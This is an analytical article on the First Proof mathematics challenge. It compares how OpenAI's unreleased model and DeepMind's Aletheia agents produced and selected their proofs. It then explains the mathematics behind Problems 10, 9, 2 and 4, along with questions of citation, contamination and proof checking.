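Both versions solved Problems 2, 9 and 10, and on Problem 5 the researchers had read only Aletheia A's answer before the deadline, so the choice between versions mattered only on Problems 7 and 8. Aletheia A alone would have solved four problems (2, 5, 9 and 10). Aletheia B alone would have solved five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), if one accepts its proof of Problem 8, on which the experts disagreed. Taking the better of the two answers to each problem raised the total to six, one more than Aletheia B alone.

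The researchers were not especially good at choosing either. On the evening of the deadline they were confident that Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 was wrong, and they guessed that Aletheia B's was wrong too. It had arrived late, they had few people who could check it, and in their experience solutions that complicated usually failed. They changed their minds only after a closer look. They also thought both answers to Problem 8 were correct, and a miscommunication with one expert led them to mark Aletheia A's correct answer to Problem 10 as incorrect. At the deadline they estimated that they had solved five problems, not six.

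DeepMind also briefly ran a third agent, Aletheia Af, which forced extra computation while generating a proof. The team stopped it to save money soon after it had produced solutions to Problems 2 and 9. To keep to two attempts per problem, the team held back Aletheia B on Problems 2, 5 and 9 until the final evening and did not read those answers before the deadline. The phrase "best of two" is slightly imprecise, since the two attempts did not always come from the same pair of agents, but holding back Aletheia B shows that the team took the limit seriously. OpenAI did not say how many attempts it meant by "a few".

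DeepMind e-mailed its solutions to the organizers at 11:07 pm Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline. The company's internal permissions did not allow the team to publish until the official solutions came out, so the team used the e-mail to prove that Aletheia had not copied the official solutions. The team published its own on 18 February, and Mohammed Abouzaid confirmed that they had existed before the deadline. The e-mail did not include Aletheia A's answer to Problem 10, because the team had sent Aletheia B's answer under Aletheia A's name. The team added the missing answer later.

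### What the answers cost

Feng and colleagues also measured the computation used to produce each answer. They give it as a multiple of what an earlier version of Aletheia had used on Erdős-1051, a problem associated with Paul Erdős. Every First Proof answer took more computation than that, but the comparison is rough because the base models had changed.

Problem 7 took far more computation than any other problem, and about ten times as much as anything the team had previously seen. The Generator needed much more computation to produce a candidate proof, and the candidate then needed more rounds to get past the Verifier. Feng and colleagues treat the amount of computation as a rough measure of how hard a problem is for the agent. Problem 7 fits this reading, since its author, Shmuel Weinberger, had included it as an open problem in a book. But the amount of computation did not indicate whether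 an answer was right, as Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 was the one with the critical flaw.

### Comparing the two runs

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Successive versions of a model in training | Two versions of Aletheia |
| Human input during the work | Strategies to retry, requests to expand proofs, exchanges with ChatGPT that staff managed | None after pasting in the problem |
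| Records released | All ten attempts; later, sample prompts meant to simulate the original exchanges | Raw prompts and outputs |
| Problems answered | Ten | Six |
| Problems the company claimed to have solved, after revision | Five | Six, with experts divided on Problem 8 |
| Human selection | Best of a few attempts on some problems | Best of two on each problem |

DeepMind's procedure is much closer than OpenAI's to what the organizers asked for. If DeepMind's account is accurate, Aletheia's proofs meet the definition of autonomy, and the main remaining complaint is about citations. Some of OpenAI's proofs might also qualify, perhaps those of Problems 9 and 10, but its records are too poor to establish which.

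The two companies also differed in which solutions they counted. The researchers Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff solved Problem 10 with the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model. They generated several answers and had the model combine the strongest two. Feng and colleagues reported this solution separately because it was "not strictly autonomous". By that standard, OpenAI would have had to set aside every proof for which its staff picked the best of several attempts.

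One advantage of OpenAI's approach was that mathematicians could examine all ten attempts, including the failures. These included proofs of Problems 4 and 6, which neither version of Aletheia answered. But experts also had to read at least five attempts that OpenAI itself would not call likely correct by 20 February. DeepMind gave them fewer bad answers to read. Three of its twelve answers were bad, and none of its preferred six were, unless the critics are right about Problem 8.

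So far, the only evidence for DeepMind's claim of autonomy is its own statement. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, repeated as fact that Aletheia had worked without human hints or dialogue. Howlett was more cautious and described this as the sort of claim that the second round's requirements would verify. He suggested that the companies might have done better than everyone else because of stronger unreleased models, better internal harnesses, or undisclosed human input.

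There is some evidence that DeepMind's harness improved its results. When the organizers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro, the two models produced two correct solutions between them, even though the organizers could choose the best of several answers. Aletheia A, which used the same base model as Deep Think, solved four problems with a single answer to each. The comparison is not exact, because the organizers may have used a slightly earlier release and Aletheia used much more computation. But it suggests that much of the gain came from making the model check and revise its own work for longer, which doesn't require a mathematician's help. No similar comparison is possible for OpenAI, because the model, the prompts and the people were all changing during the same week.

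## Problems 9 and 10: solved by public models with help from earlier work

Problems 9 and 10 are the only two that OpenAI's unreleased model, both versions of Aletheia and public models all solved. Years earlier, machine-learning researchers had published the main shortcut for Problem 10, and Problem 9's author had published a very similar theorem in 2024.

### Problem 10: fitting an array with missing entries

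A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of directions, called modes. A list has one mode and a table has two. *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions Exploiting Kronecker Structure* (Brust and Kolda, 2026) uses a three-mode example from chemistry. For each of five samples, an instrument records how strongly the sample glows at 201 wavelengths when lit at each of 61 wavelengths. That gives 201 × 61 × 5 = 61,305 numbers.

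A CP decomposition approximates such an array by a sum of r simple pieces. Each piece has one list of numbers per mode, and its value at any position is the product of one number from each list. In the chemistry example, r is 3 because the samples contain three compounds. The lists show each compound's spectrum.

Problem 10 is about arrays in which most entries are missing and the values should vary smoothly along at least one dimension, as they do in a spectrum. Assuming smoothness can make up for a lot of missing data. Brust and Kolda recovered three compounds from 1,000 of an array's 61,305 entries, while a standard method that did not assume smoothness got two of the three badly wrong.

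The usual approach is to hold all the modes fixed except one, solve for that one, and then move on to the next. Tamara Kolda's question concerned a single step of this kind. If the mode has n positions, the step has to find an n × r table of values. To keep the values smooth, one writes the table as KW, where K is a known n × n matrix, called the kernel matrix, and W is an n × r table of unknown weights. Fitting the weights to the q observed entries gives a system of nr linear equations:

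(FᵀF + λ(I ⊗ K)) w = b

Here w is the list of unknown weights, and F is the matrix that turns weights into predictions for the observed entries. The number λ sets how strongly to penalize roughness, I ⊗ K is a large matrix with r copies of K down its diagonal, and b comes from the observed data.

Solving m linear equations by a standard direct method takes on the order of m³ operations, so this system takes n³r³. Building the matrix takes another qn²r². Larsen, Kolda and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of fitting smooth modes in *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS* and solved the equations directly.

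### Multiplying without building the matrix

Kolda specified the method to use, preconditioned conjugate gradients. It starts from a guess for w, measures the difference between the two sides of the equation, and improves the guess step by step, choosing each new direction so as not to undo earlier progress. Each step needs only the product of the matrix and one vector, not the matrix itself. A preconditioner is a rough substitute for the matrix that is easy to invert, and a good one greatly reduces the number of steps.

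A solver therefore had to supply a fast way to multiply, a preconditioner and an analysis of the costs, without ever doing work in proportion to the full array. The multiplication in the AI answers works like this for a table X of trial weights:

1. Multiply X by K to get a smooth table U. This takes about n²r operations.
2. For each observed entry, take the row of U for its position and the r numbers that the fixed modes supply for that entry. Multiply them in pairs and add the results to get a prediction. Over all the observed entries this takes about qr operations.
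3. Multiply each prediction by the same r numbers and add the result to the matching row of a new table, Y. This takes another qr operations.
4. Multiply Y by K and add λU, for about n²r more.

The shortcut never uses the missing entries. Kolda's official solution also avoids them, but it takes qnr operations per step because it applies the kernel matrix K separately for every observed entry. The shortcut applies K once to the whole table and reuses the result for all entries at the same position.

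If n = 100, r = 10 and q = 10,000, there are 1,000 unknown weights. The computation required is roughly as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Task | Order of work | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Build the matrix, once | qn²r² | 10 billion |
| Solve the system directly, once | n³r³ | 1 billion |
| One multiplication in Kolda's official solution | qnr | 10 million |
| One multiplication with the shortcut | qr + n²r | 200,000 |
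| One multiplication after adding up the observations in advance | n²r + nr² | 110,000 |

With the shortcut, the multiplications for fifty steps would take about 10 million operations, roughly a thousandth of what the direct method needs. Kolda's solution, already a large improvement on the direct method, would take 500 million, or 50 times as many as the shortcut.

The method in the last row of the table comes from Aletheia A and from the combined answer that Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff got from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model. The solver first adds up the observations at each of the n positions into a small r × r matrix. Each multiplication then uses those matrices, so the amount of computation it takes no longer depends on q. Feng and colleagues point out that this improves on both the official solution and Aletheia B's answer, which used the ordinary shortcut.

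In the example, preparing the small tables takes about a million operations and saves 90,000 per step, so the method reduces the total work after about a dozen steps. But if q is smaller than nr, each step takes more operations than with the ordinary shortcut. The combined Deep Think answer also included a second method, which still handles every observation at each step but multiplies by K once instead of twice. According to the answer, the first method is better for large datasets and the second where memory or setup time is scarce.

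### The uncited source

In the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Kolda wrote that the best AI answer contained an insight she had not yet had, though it was "obvious in hindsight". Both systems had given her similar answers, and she wrote that only this similarity made her suspect a known result. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a 2016 paper that the models had not cited.

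That paper is by Airola and Pahikkala, who work on machine learning with kernels. Brust and Kolda trace the idea back further, to a 2014 paper in which Pahikkala computed essentially the same kind of product. Neither paper is about tensor decomposition.

In her essay, Kolda describes what the models did as "plagiarizing existing literature". She may be right, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The shortcut comes from splitting one matrix product into two, which two strong models could each have worked out. Kolda was also not sure that the 2016 paper was the only source. But not everyone who tries the problem thinks of the shortcut. For example, *Comprehensive Solution to Question 10* (Wolz and Althöfer, 10 February 2026) gives a method that takes on the order of qnr operations per multiplication, the same as Kolda's.

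Kolda planned to borrow from the AI answer and to credit its ideas better. In their March paper, which the *SIAM Journal on Scientific Computing* has accepted, she and Johannes Brust replaced the multiplication in their February solution with the shortcut, cited both earlier papers and acknowledged the AI answers.

They also took the main idea for their new preconditioner from several similar AI answers. The preconditioner treats the observed entries as if they were spread evenly over the whole array. If 1 percent of the entries are known, it replaces the pattern of known and missing entries with a factor of 0.01 everywhere. The resulting matrix is easy to invert because it breaks down into the n × n kernel matrix and a small r × r matrix.

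To test the method, Brust and Kolda kept 50,000 entries, or 0.37 percent, of a simulation of fluid flowing past an obstacle. With r = 25, their method was more than 253 times as fast as the direct solver and gave a similar picture of the flow. Without the preconditioner, the iterative method was much slower and, for larger r, less accurate.

In Brust and Kolda's experiments, the new methods were up to 500 times as fast as the direct method of 2024. This figure overstates what the AI answers contributed, because it includes any speedup from their own February solution. They did not report how much faster the new version is than that solution. But the AI answers clearly improved research they thought they had finished, and few other attempts on the ten problems have had such a concrete use.

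### Problem 9: a test for hidden scale factors

In computer vision, a 3 × 4 matrix can describe a camera. It turns a point in space, written with four coordinates, into a point in a picture, written with three. Problem 9 starts with at least five such matrices, which must be generic, meaning that their entries satisfy no special relations.

For any ordered choice of four of the n cameras, with repeats allowed, taking one row from each camera gives a 4 × 4 matrix. Each camera has three rows, so there are 3⁴ = 81 such matrices, and their determinants form a 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 tensor. There is one tensor for each choice of four cameras, which makes n⁴ tensors in total, or 625 for five cameras.

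Now suppose that someone multiplies each tensor by its own scale factor, which may be different for every choice of cameras α, β, γ and δ. Joe Kileel asked whether a test can detect when the factors split into a product of four numbers, one for each place:

λ<sub>αβγδ</sub> = u<sub>α</sub> v<sub>β</sub> w<sub>γ</sub> x<sub>δ</sub>

With five cameras there are 625 tensors, and 620 of them have scale factors. The other five use the same camera four times and are always zero, because any four rows from a three-row matrix include a repeat. If the scale factors split, 20 numbers determine all 620.

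The test has to consist of polynomial equations in the entries of the scaled tensors. The equations must be the same whatever the cameras are, and their degrees must not grow with the number of cameras.

Such a test exists, and Kileel and the best public-model answer both used its equations. These equations come from arranging all the tensors into one table with 3n rows and 27n³ columns, or 15 rows and 3,375 columns for five cameras. The rows correspond to the first of the four cameras and the columns to the other three. Assigning the rows to the second, third or fourth camera instead gives three more tables.

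Before any scaling, every column of the first table is a combination of the same four columns, which come from stacking all the camera matrices vertically. The table therefore has rank at most 4, so the determinant formed from any five rows and any five columns is zero. These determinants are called the 5 × 5 minors, and the test is whether all of them are zero in all four tables. More cameras mean more minors, but each one is still a polynomial of degree 5.

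One direction of the proof is short. If the scale factors split, scaling only multiplies whole rows and columns by nonzero numbers. That does not change the rank, so the minors are still zero.

### Three ways to finish the proof

The hard part is to show the converse, that the scale factors must split if all the minors are zero. Kileel did this by calculation. He first simplified the problem so that the scale factor equals 1 whenever camera 1 fills exactly three of the four places. Then he picked particular 5 × 5 blocks whose determinants involve only a few of the remaining factors. In the first of these, the determinant has the form

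s · λ · (λ − λ′)

where λ and λ′ are two of the scale factors and s depends only on the cameras. The scale factors are not zero, and s is not zero for generic cameras, so the determinant can vanish only if λ = λ′. To show that s is generically nonzero, Kileel needed just one set of cameras for which the determinant does not vanish, and he found one by trying random numbers on a computer.

Repeating this step twice more shows that every factor is a power of a single number c. A factor equals c if camera 1 fills two of the places, c² if it fills one, and c³ if it fills none. Factors with this pattern split in the required way.

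The public model's proof was more abstract. The columns of the unscaled table span a four-dimensional space. The model gave an argument that rescaling the coordinates leaves a generic space of this kind unchanged only if every coordinate is multiplied by the same number. It then used this, in what Kileel called "a somewhat fidgety way", to show that the scale factors split.

Aletheia A finished its proof in another way. It first showed that each scale factor has a separate contribution from the camera in each of the four places. For example, every scale factor is the product of a number that depends only on the first camera and a number that depends only on the other three. It then divided each scale factor by the product of its four separate contributions and showed that replacing any one camera does not change the result.

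The remaining step was to show that any choice of four cameras can be changed into any other by replacing one camera at a time, without all four ever being the same. Aletheia A gave an explicit route through the choice (1, 2, 3, 4). The quotient is therefore the same constant everywhere, and the scale factors split. All four experts accepted this proof, and both experts who read Aletheia B's proof accepted that one.

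Some public models answered that no such test exists, and Kileel thought they had become confused about the setup partway through. Tom de Groot has since produced a Lean-checked proof of Problem 9. The only remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the original.

Kileel had also published the closest precedent. In 2024 he, Miao and Lerman proved a theorem about the corresponding tensors with three indices, and Problem 9 is the four-index version. A model that found and understood that paper would have what he called a "warm-start". The best answer came from the prompt that discouraged web search, so any help from the paper probably came through training.

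### Is adapting an earlier result contamination or skill?

The case for calling it contamination starts from the test's purpose, which was to separate solving problems from searching the literature. Kolda thinks a model is more likely to solve a problem when the general approach is common in published work. If so, the score of two out of ten partly reflects which problems happened to resemble earlier papers, and a different set of problems could have produced a quite different score.

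The organizers screened for earlier answers they didn't know about, but this could not reliably catch such resemblances. When a model uses a published idea without naming its source, nothing in the answer shows that the idea is old. Kolda noticed only because she had two similar answers to compare. The screening rule did not apply to Problem 9, since Kileel knew his own paper and it did not answer the question.

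Mathematicians routinely work this way, which is the argument for calling it a research skill. Kileel built on his own theorem to get from three indices to four, and that doesn't count against his proof.

Problem 10 is an especially good example of the skill. Kolda, who co-wrote a textbook on tensor decompositions, had not come across the shortcut, which was in papers from another field under another name. If the models took it from those papers, they identified a technique for training kernel methods as a way to speed up her tensor problem. Kolda writes that models can often do this even when they have to combine several sources with different terminology.

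Earlier work did not always enable the public models to solve a problem. The human proof for Problem 5 also closely follows an older paper, but the public models garbled parts of the argument. Although a sketch for Problem 1 was online, they did not turn it into a proof. Even on Problem 9, some runs ended with the wrong answer.

The second reading is the more convincing description of what the models did. They had to adapt earlier work to a new question and get the details right, which is real mathematical work and was useful to Kolda. But the first reading is right about how far the result extends. The two successes are good evidence that public models in February 2026 could sometimes apply a known method to a new lemma, and weak evidence that they could find an approach with no close precedent. The failures on the other eight problems suggest that they seldom could.

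Leaving out the source is a fault on either reading. If Kolda had not looked for it, she might have published the shortcut as new, without crediting Airola and Pahikkala.

A much clearer kind of contamination began once the problems were public. Armstrong and colleagues report that in one run their model found a very recent write-up of a theorem closely resembling the one it needed. They suspected that another First Proof participant had posted it, and from then on they told their models not to use references from 2026.

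The organizers finished testing before they released the problems, so this could not have affected their own results on Problems 9 and 10, but it could have affected anyone who let a model search the web later that week. DeepMind's e-mail to the organizers before the deadline shows that Aletheia did not copy the official solutions. Aletheia could still have come across another participant's attempt, though there is no sign that it did.

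## Problem 2: one proof withdrawn, another accepted

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed to have solved Problem 2. OpenAI withdrew its proof six days later, while every expert DeepMind consulted accepted the proofs from both versions of Aletheia. GPT-5.2 Pro had already failed to solve the problem in the organizers' tests, although its argument began the same way as a correct proof.

### One function for every representation

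Paul Nelson's problem uses a number system in which distance depends on divisibility. In the 5-adic numbers, for example, two whole numbers are close together if a high power of 5 divides their difference, so 1 is closer to 626 than to 2. Size works the same way, so 5 has size 1/5 and 1/5 has size 5. The 5-adic integers are the numbers of size at most 1, and the units are the numbers of size exactly 1. The 5-adic numbers are a typical example of what number theorists call a non-archimedean local field, and Problem 2 covers all such fields.

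The invertible n × n matrices with entries in the field form a group. A representation of this group assigns each matrix a transformation of a vector space, in a way that respects multiplication. The problem involves a representation Π of the group of invertible (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices and a representation π of the n × n group. Both are irreducible, meaning they contain no smaller representation. Both are also generic, meaning their vectors can be written as Whittaker functions, which are functions on the group that obey a fixed rule. W is one of these functions for Π, and V is one for π.

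Each π has a conductor, a power of 5 that measures how complicated it is. If the conductor is 5<sup>c</sup>, let Q be 1/5<sup>c</sup>, and let u<sub>Q</sub> be the identity matrix with Q added in the last column, just above the bottom entry. Nelson asked about the Rankin–Selberg integral

∫ W(g⁺u<sub>Q</sub>) V(g) |det g|<sup>s − 1/2</sup> dg

Here g runs over the n × n matrices, where matrices that differ only by certain triangular factors count as one, and g⁺ is g with an added row and column that are zero except for a 1 in the new corner. Must there be one W such that, for every π, some V makes the integral finite and nonzero for every complex number s?

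The answer is yes. The difficulty comes from the order of the choices. If a solver may look at π before choosing W, the problem is much easier and the solution is well known, as Nelson points out in the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published. In his version, the solver must choose W first, and that same W must work for infinitely many representations with arbitrarily large conductors. Only V and the shift u<sub>Q</sub> can change with π, and the conductor determines the shift. Some of the public models' answers had failed on this point.

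Number theorists want such a W to study L-functions, which are functions of s that combine arithmetic information from all the prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function is the simplest. Many L-functions are equal to a "global" integral, apart from local factors like the integral above. The global integral gives no information about the L-function if a local factor is zero, so mathematicians need the factor to be nonzero and its size to be controlled. They can then study the size of the L-function by asking how evenly automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, spread out. With a fixed W, they can do this for a whole family of representations at once. Mathematicians had already used the case n = 1 in this way, and an earlier result for general n needed an average over many shifts, where Nelson uses one shift.

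### The step that everyone got right

Nelson, Aletheia A and GPT-5.2 Pro (in its best attempt) all began by choosing a W that is 1 on K and zero elsewhere, except where the Whittaker rule forces a value. Here K is the group of n × n matrices with integer entries whose determinant is a unit. A standard theorem guarantees that every Π contains such a function.

This choice settles most of the problem. Every matrix in K has a determinant of size 1, so s drops out of the integral. The integral is finite because K is compact, which roughly means that it has no parts that run off to infinity. What remains is

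∫<sub>K</sub> V(k) ψ(−Qk<sub>nn</sub>) dk

where k<sub>nn</sub> is the bottom right entry of k. The function ψ turns a 5-adic number into a point on the unit circle. It sends every integer to 1 and a/5 to e<sup>2πia/5</sup>. The solver now has to find a V for which this integral is not zero, and Nelson calls this the key point.

### A Gauss sum modulo 5

When n = 1, the matrices are single numbers and the integral is a Gauss sum. V must be a multiple of a character χ, a function with χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). One example is the quadratic character modulo 5, which is 1 for the squares (1 and 4) and −1 for 2 and 3. Its conductor is 5, so Q = 1/5, and the integral is the average of four terms.

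| a | χ(a) | e<sup>−2πia/5</sup> | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 − 0.951i | 0.309 − 0.951i |
| 2 | −1 | −0.809 − 0.588i | 0.809 + 0.588i |
| 3 | −1 | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.809 − 0.588i |
| 4 | 1 | 0.309 + 0.951i | 0.309 + 0.951i |
| Total | 0 | −1 | 2.236 = √5 |

The second column shows why the problem includes a shift. The integral would otherwise be the average of χ alone, which is zero. The shift makes the total √5 and the average √5/4, or about 0.56.

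The four products all have length 1 but point in four different directions, so they partly cancel and the total is √5. If they were all equal, the total would have length 4.

GPT-5.2 Pro tried to choose V so that the function inside the integral would be constant wherever it was not zero. The integral of a nonzero constant can't vanish, so this would have finished the proof. But the table shows that this strategy fails for n = 1. V has to be a multiple of χ, so the solver can choose only its scale, and the terms vary whatever the scale.

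The strategy fails for larger n too. Multiplying a matrix k by a unit z multiplies V(k) by a nonzero number that depends only on z. So if V is nonzero at k, it is nonzero at every such multiple of k, and the wave factor ψ generally varies among these multiples in a way that V does not cancel. GPT-5.2 Pro avoided the difficulty by citing a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which supposedly provided a V that is zero outside a small region, but no such V exists. Nelson found the error by looking for the first place where the proof assumed more about where V vanishes than is generally true.

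### Nelson's proof

Nelson also arrives at a constant, but he transforms the integral first. His main tool is the Godement–Jacquet functional equation, which relates an integral of V against a function φ to an integral of V(g<sup>−1</sup>) against the Fourier transform of φ. The Fourier transform expresses a function as a combination of waves and can turn a wave confined to a block into a plain block in a different place.

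1. Nelson writes the shifted integral as an integral over all invertible n × n matrices. In this form φ is a wave multiplied by a block, where the block is a function that is 1 on certain matrices and 0 on the rest.
2. He applies the functional equation. The transform of φ is constant on the matrices with integer entries whose last row is congruent to (0, …, 0, 1) modulo 5<sup>c</sup>, and it is zero elsewhere. A second function, which depends only on the size of the determinant, cancels the L-functions in the equation and keeps only the matrices in K. Together these matrices form a congruence subgroup, K₁(5<sup>c</sup>).
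3. For V he uses the newvector, moved by a diagonal matrix. The newvector is the function in π that K₁(5<sup>c</sup>) leaves unchanged, scaled to equal 1 at the identity matrix. The conductor is by definition the smallest power of 5 for which π contains a nonzero function with this property.

The newvector equals 1 on all of K₁(5<sup>c</sup>), so the transformed integral is a constant times the positive volume of that subgroup. Nelson's formula also gives the size of the original integral, |Q|<sup>−n/2</sup> up to a bounded factor. In the Gauss sum example, the formula gives exactly √5/4, because one unit in four is congruent to 1 modulo 5.

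### Aletheia's proof

Feng and colleagues printed the proof by Aletheia A, their preferred answer. It replaces the functional equation with Fourier analysis on a finite set. If c = 0, the wave factor is always 1 and the newvector equals 1 on K, so the integral is the volume of K. For larger c, the proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the integral vanishes for every shift of the newvector by a matrix in K.

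The argument sorts the matrices in K by their last row modulo 5<sup>c</sup>. Let H(r) be the integral of the newvector over the matrices with last row r. The integrals that are supposed to vanish are then the values of the Fourier transform of H at all vectors with at least one entry not divisible by 5. The transform can therefore be nonzero only at vectors whose entries are all divisible by 5, so adding a multiple of 5<sup>c−1</sup> to the last row does not change H.

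Aletheia A then added up H over the 5<sup>n</sup> rows that one can reach from (0, …, 0, 1) by such changes, and found two different totals:

- H is positive at (0, …, 0, 1), because the newvector equals 1 on K₁(5<sup>c</sup>). All the other values are the same, so the total is positive.
- The total is also the integral of the newvector over the larger subgroup K₁(5<sup>c−1</sup>). Averaging over that subgroup produces a function that the subgroup leaves unchanged. The conductor is exactly 5<sup>c</sup>, so the only such function in π is zero, and the total is zero.

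Some shifted newvector must therefore give a nonzero integral. In the example modulo 5, the values of H for rows 0 to 4 are 0, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. These values would all be equal if every Gauss sum vanished, so at least one Gauss sum is nonzero.

This proof is shorter than Nelson's and easier to follow, and it fully answers the question he posed. Unlike his, however, it does not identify the V that works or give the size of the integral. Estimating an L-function requires that size, so Nelson's proof is more useful for the applications he had in mind.

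Feng and colleagues give two different counts of the experts who approved, without explaining the difference. Their summary table lists four out of four for Problem 2, but in their text three out of three agreed that both Aletheia solutions were correct. Perhaps a fourth expert read only the preferred answer, as two of the experts on Problem 9 did. Nobody dissented in either count. DeepMind's team called Aletheia A's proof "flawless" apart from its two imprecise citations, and before the deadline the team had also judged Aletheia Af's solution correct.

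### OpenAI's withdrawn proof

Howlett reported early doubts about at least one of OpenAI's six favoured solutions but did not name the problem, so the doubts may not have concerned Problem 2. He described most of the submissions from all participants as "very convincing nonsense", and several that had looked credible were in question almost as soon as the official answers came out.

OpenAI did not identify the faulty step when it withdrew the proof. The official commentary that helped change OpenAI's mind discusses only the organizers' own tests, where the models either let W depend on π or tried to make the integrand constant. OpenAI's proof may have contained one of these errors, but the company's statement does not confirm this.

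OpenAI had put this proof in the group it trusted despite having access to ChatGPT and expert feedback. Lee described Problems 4 and 6, but not Problem 2, as coming from fields familiar to many on the team.

### How to tell the proofs apart

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof relies on a false result, whereas the theorems Aletheia A's proof relies on exist and apply. A reader who skimmed the two would have had little reason to trust one over the other, because both choose the right W, reach the same integral, rely on supposedly known results at the crucial point and have incomplete citations.

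Testing the simplest case can quickly expose that kind of error. A number theorist who set n = 1 would recognize the Gauss sum and know that its terms vary. Passing the test doesn't prove an argument correct, because it can be sound for n = 1 and fail for larger matrices. The test also requires someone who knows what the simplest case should look like.

AI checkers also caught more errors when they examined proofs in smaller steps. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun tested checkers on 21 First Proof solutions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. He included OpenAI's proof of Problem 2 as one of two especially deceptive examples. A checker succeeded on an invalid proof only if it found a step that was actually wrong. GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, did this for fewer than eight of the ten on average. A related model that read one sentence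 at a time caught nine, including OpenAI's proof. Sun's own agent, which had to justify every step in writing and find support for every outside theorem, caught all ten. It also accepted both of Aletheia's proofs of Problem 2.

The extra strictness also led Sun's agent to reject three valid proofs of other problems because they left out assumptions that specialists take for granted. Its overall score of 18 out of 21 was therefore no better than that of the sentence-by-sentence reader. The results may also be contaminated, because the proofs and the experts' verdicts had been online for months. Sun discarded any run whose logs mentioned First Proof. He also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could classify all 21 correctly when he simply asked it to find flaws, and he suspected that it had learned from the public discussion, which would not have been available to a checker in February.

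## Problems 4 and 6: proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model

Public models failed on Problems 4 and 6, and neither version of Aletheia answered them. OpenAI's unreleased model proved both, and its proofs have since passed a computer check in Lean. The remaining dispute is about credit for Problem 6, because OpenAI's prompt told the model which method to try.

### Problem 4: a way of adding polynomials

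Nikhil Srivastava's problem is about polynomials that begin with xⁿ and have only real roots. The finite free convolution combines two of them, p and q, into a third polynomial of the same degree, written p ⊞ q. Pairing each root of p with a root of q and adding the two numbers in each pair gives n sums, which are the roots of a new polynomial. The average of these polynomials over all n! possible pairings is p ⊞ q.

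The polynomials x² − 1 and x² − 4 have roots ±1 and ±2, which can be paired in two ways. One pairing gives the sums 3 and −3, which are the roots of x² − 9. The other gives 1 and −1, which are the roots of x² − 1. The average of these two new polynomials is x² − 5.

The average of two polynomials with only real roots may have no real roots. For example, the average of (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² is x² + 1. Joseph Walsh proved in 1922 that the finite free convolution of two such polynomials always has only real roots, and both successful proofs of Problem 4 depend on that fact.

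The problem defined the same operation through coefficients. If a<sub>i</sub> is the coefficient of x<sup>n−i</sup> in p, and b<sub>j</sub> is the coefficient of x<sup>n−j</sup> in q, then the coefficient of x<sup>n−k</sup> in p ⊞ q is

c<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> [(n − i)! (n − j)! / (n! (n − k)!)] a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>

The other ingredient is a measure of how crowded the roots are. One can picture the roots λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>n</sub> as charges on a line that repel each other with a force of 1 divided by their distance. The net force on a root is its score, and Φ is the sum of the squared scores:

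Φ(p) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> 1/(λ<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>j</sub>))²

Φ is very large when two roots nearly coincide, and infinite when they do. Its reciprocal is therefore a measure of how well separated the roots are. Srivastava asked whether the following inequality always holds:

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

### The analogy with Fisher information

The inequality copies one from information theory. For a random quantity X, the score at a point is the slope of the probability density divided by the density itself. The Fisher information I(X) is the average of the squared score, so it is high when the density has a sharp peak. For a bell curve, 1/I(X) is the variance. Stam's inequality states that if X and Y are independent, then

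1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y)

Bell curves give equality, because the variances of independent quantities add up.

In Problem 4, polynomials replace random quantities, the convolution replaces addition, and Hermite polynomials, such as x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, replace bell curves. *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier, 2026) reports that Dimitri Shlyakhtenko conjectured the polynomial version in 2015.

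### Degrees 2 and 3

In degree 2, the two roots have scores 1/d and −1/d, where d is the gap between them. So Φ is 2/d², and 1/Φ is half the squared gap.

| Polynomial | Roots | Squared gap | 1/Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | ±1 | 4 | 2 |
| x² − 4 | ±2 | 16 | 8 |
| x² − 5, their convolution | ±√5 | 20 | 10 |

Here 2 + 8 = 10, so the two sides are equal. This happens for every pair of quadratics. The squared gap of x² + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub> is a<sub>1</sub>² − 4a<sub>2</sub>, and the convolution has coefficients a<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>/2 + b<sub>2</sub>. Its squared gap is

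(a<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>)² − 4a<sub>2</sub> − 2a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> − 4b<sub>2</sub> = (a<sub>1</sub>² − 4a<sub>2</sub>) + (b<sub>1</sub>² − 4b<sub>2</sub>)

The squared gaps simply add up, and the problem is trivial.

In degree 3 the two sides can differ. Moving all the roots by the same amount does not affect Φ, so one can assume that they average zero and write the cubic as x³ − sx + t. A short calculation gives

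1/Φ = 2s/9 − 3t²/(2s²)

The convolution of two such cubics adds their values of s and their values of t, so the first term of the formula contributes equally to both sides of the inequality. In the second term, the ratio t/s for the convolution is a weighted average of the ratios for p and q. Its square is therefore no larger than the sum of their squares, which proves the inequality for cubics.

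For example, the polynomial x³ − 7x + 6 has roots −3, 1 and 2, and its 1/Φ is about 0.45. Its mirror image, x³ − 7x − 6, has the same value. Their convolution is x³ − 14x, which has evenly spaced roots and a 1/Φ of 3.11, far more than 0.45 + 0.45.

This approach fails in degree 4. Even when the roots average zero, the last coefficient of the convolution is a<sub>4</sub> + b<sub>4</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>/6. The coefficients therefore no longer simply add, and 1/Φ becomes a ratio of two much longer expressions. A general proof needs some way to track the roots themselves. In the organizers' tests, only one answer from a public model attempted degree 4 and above.

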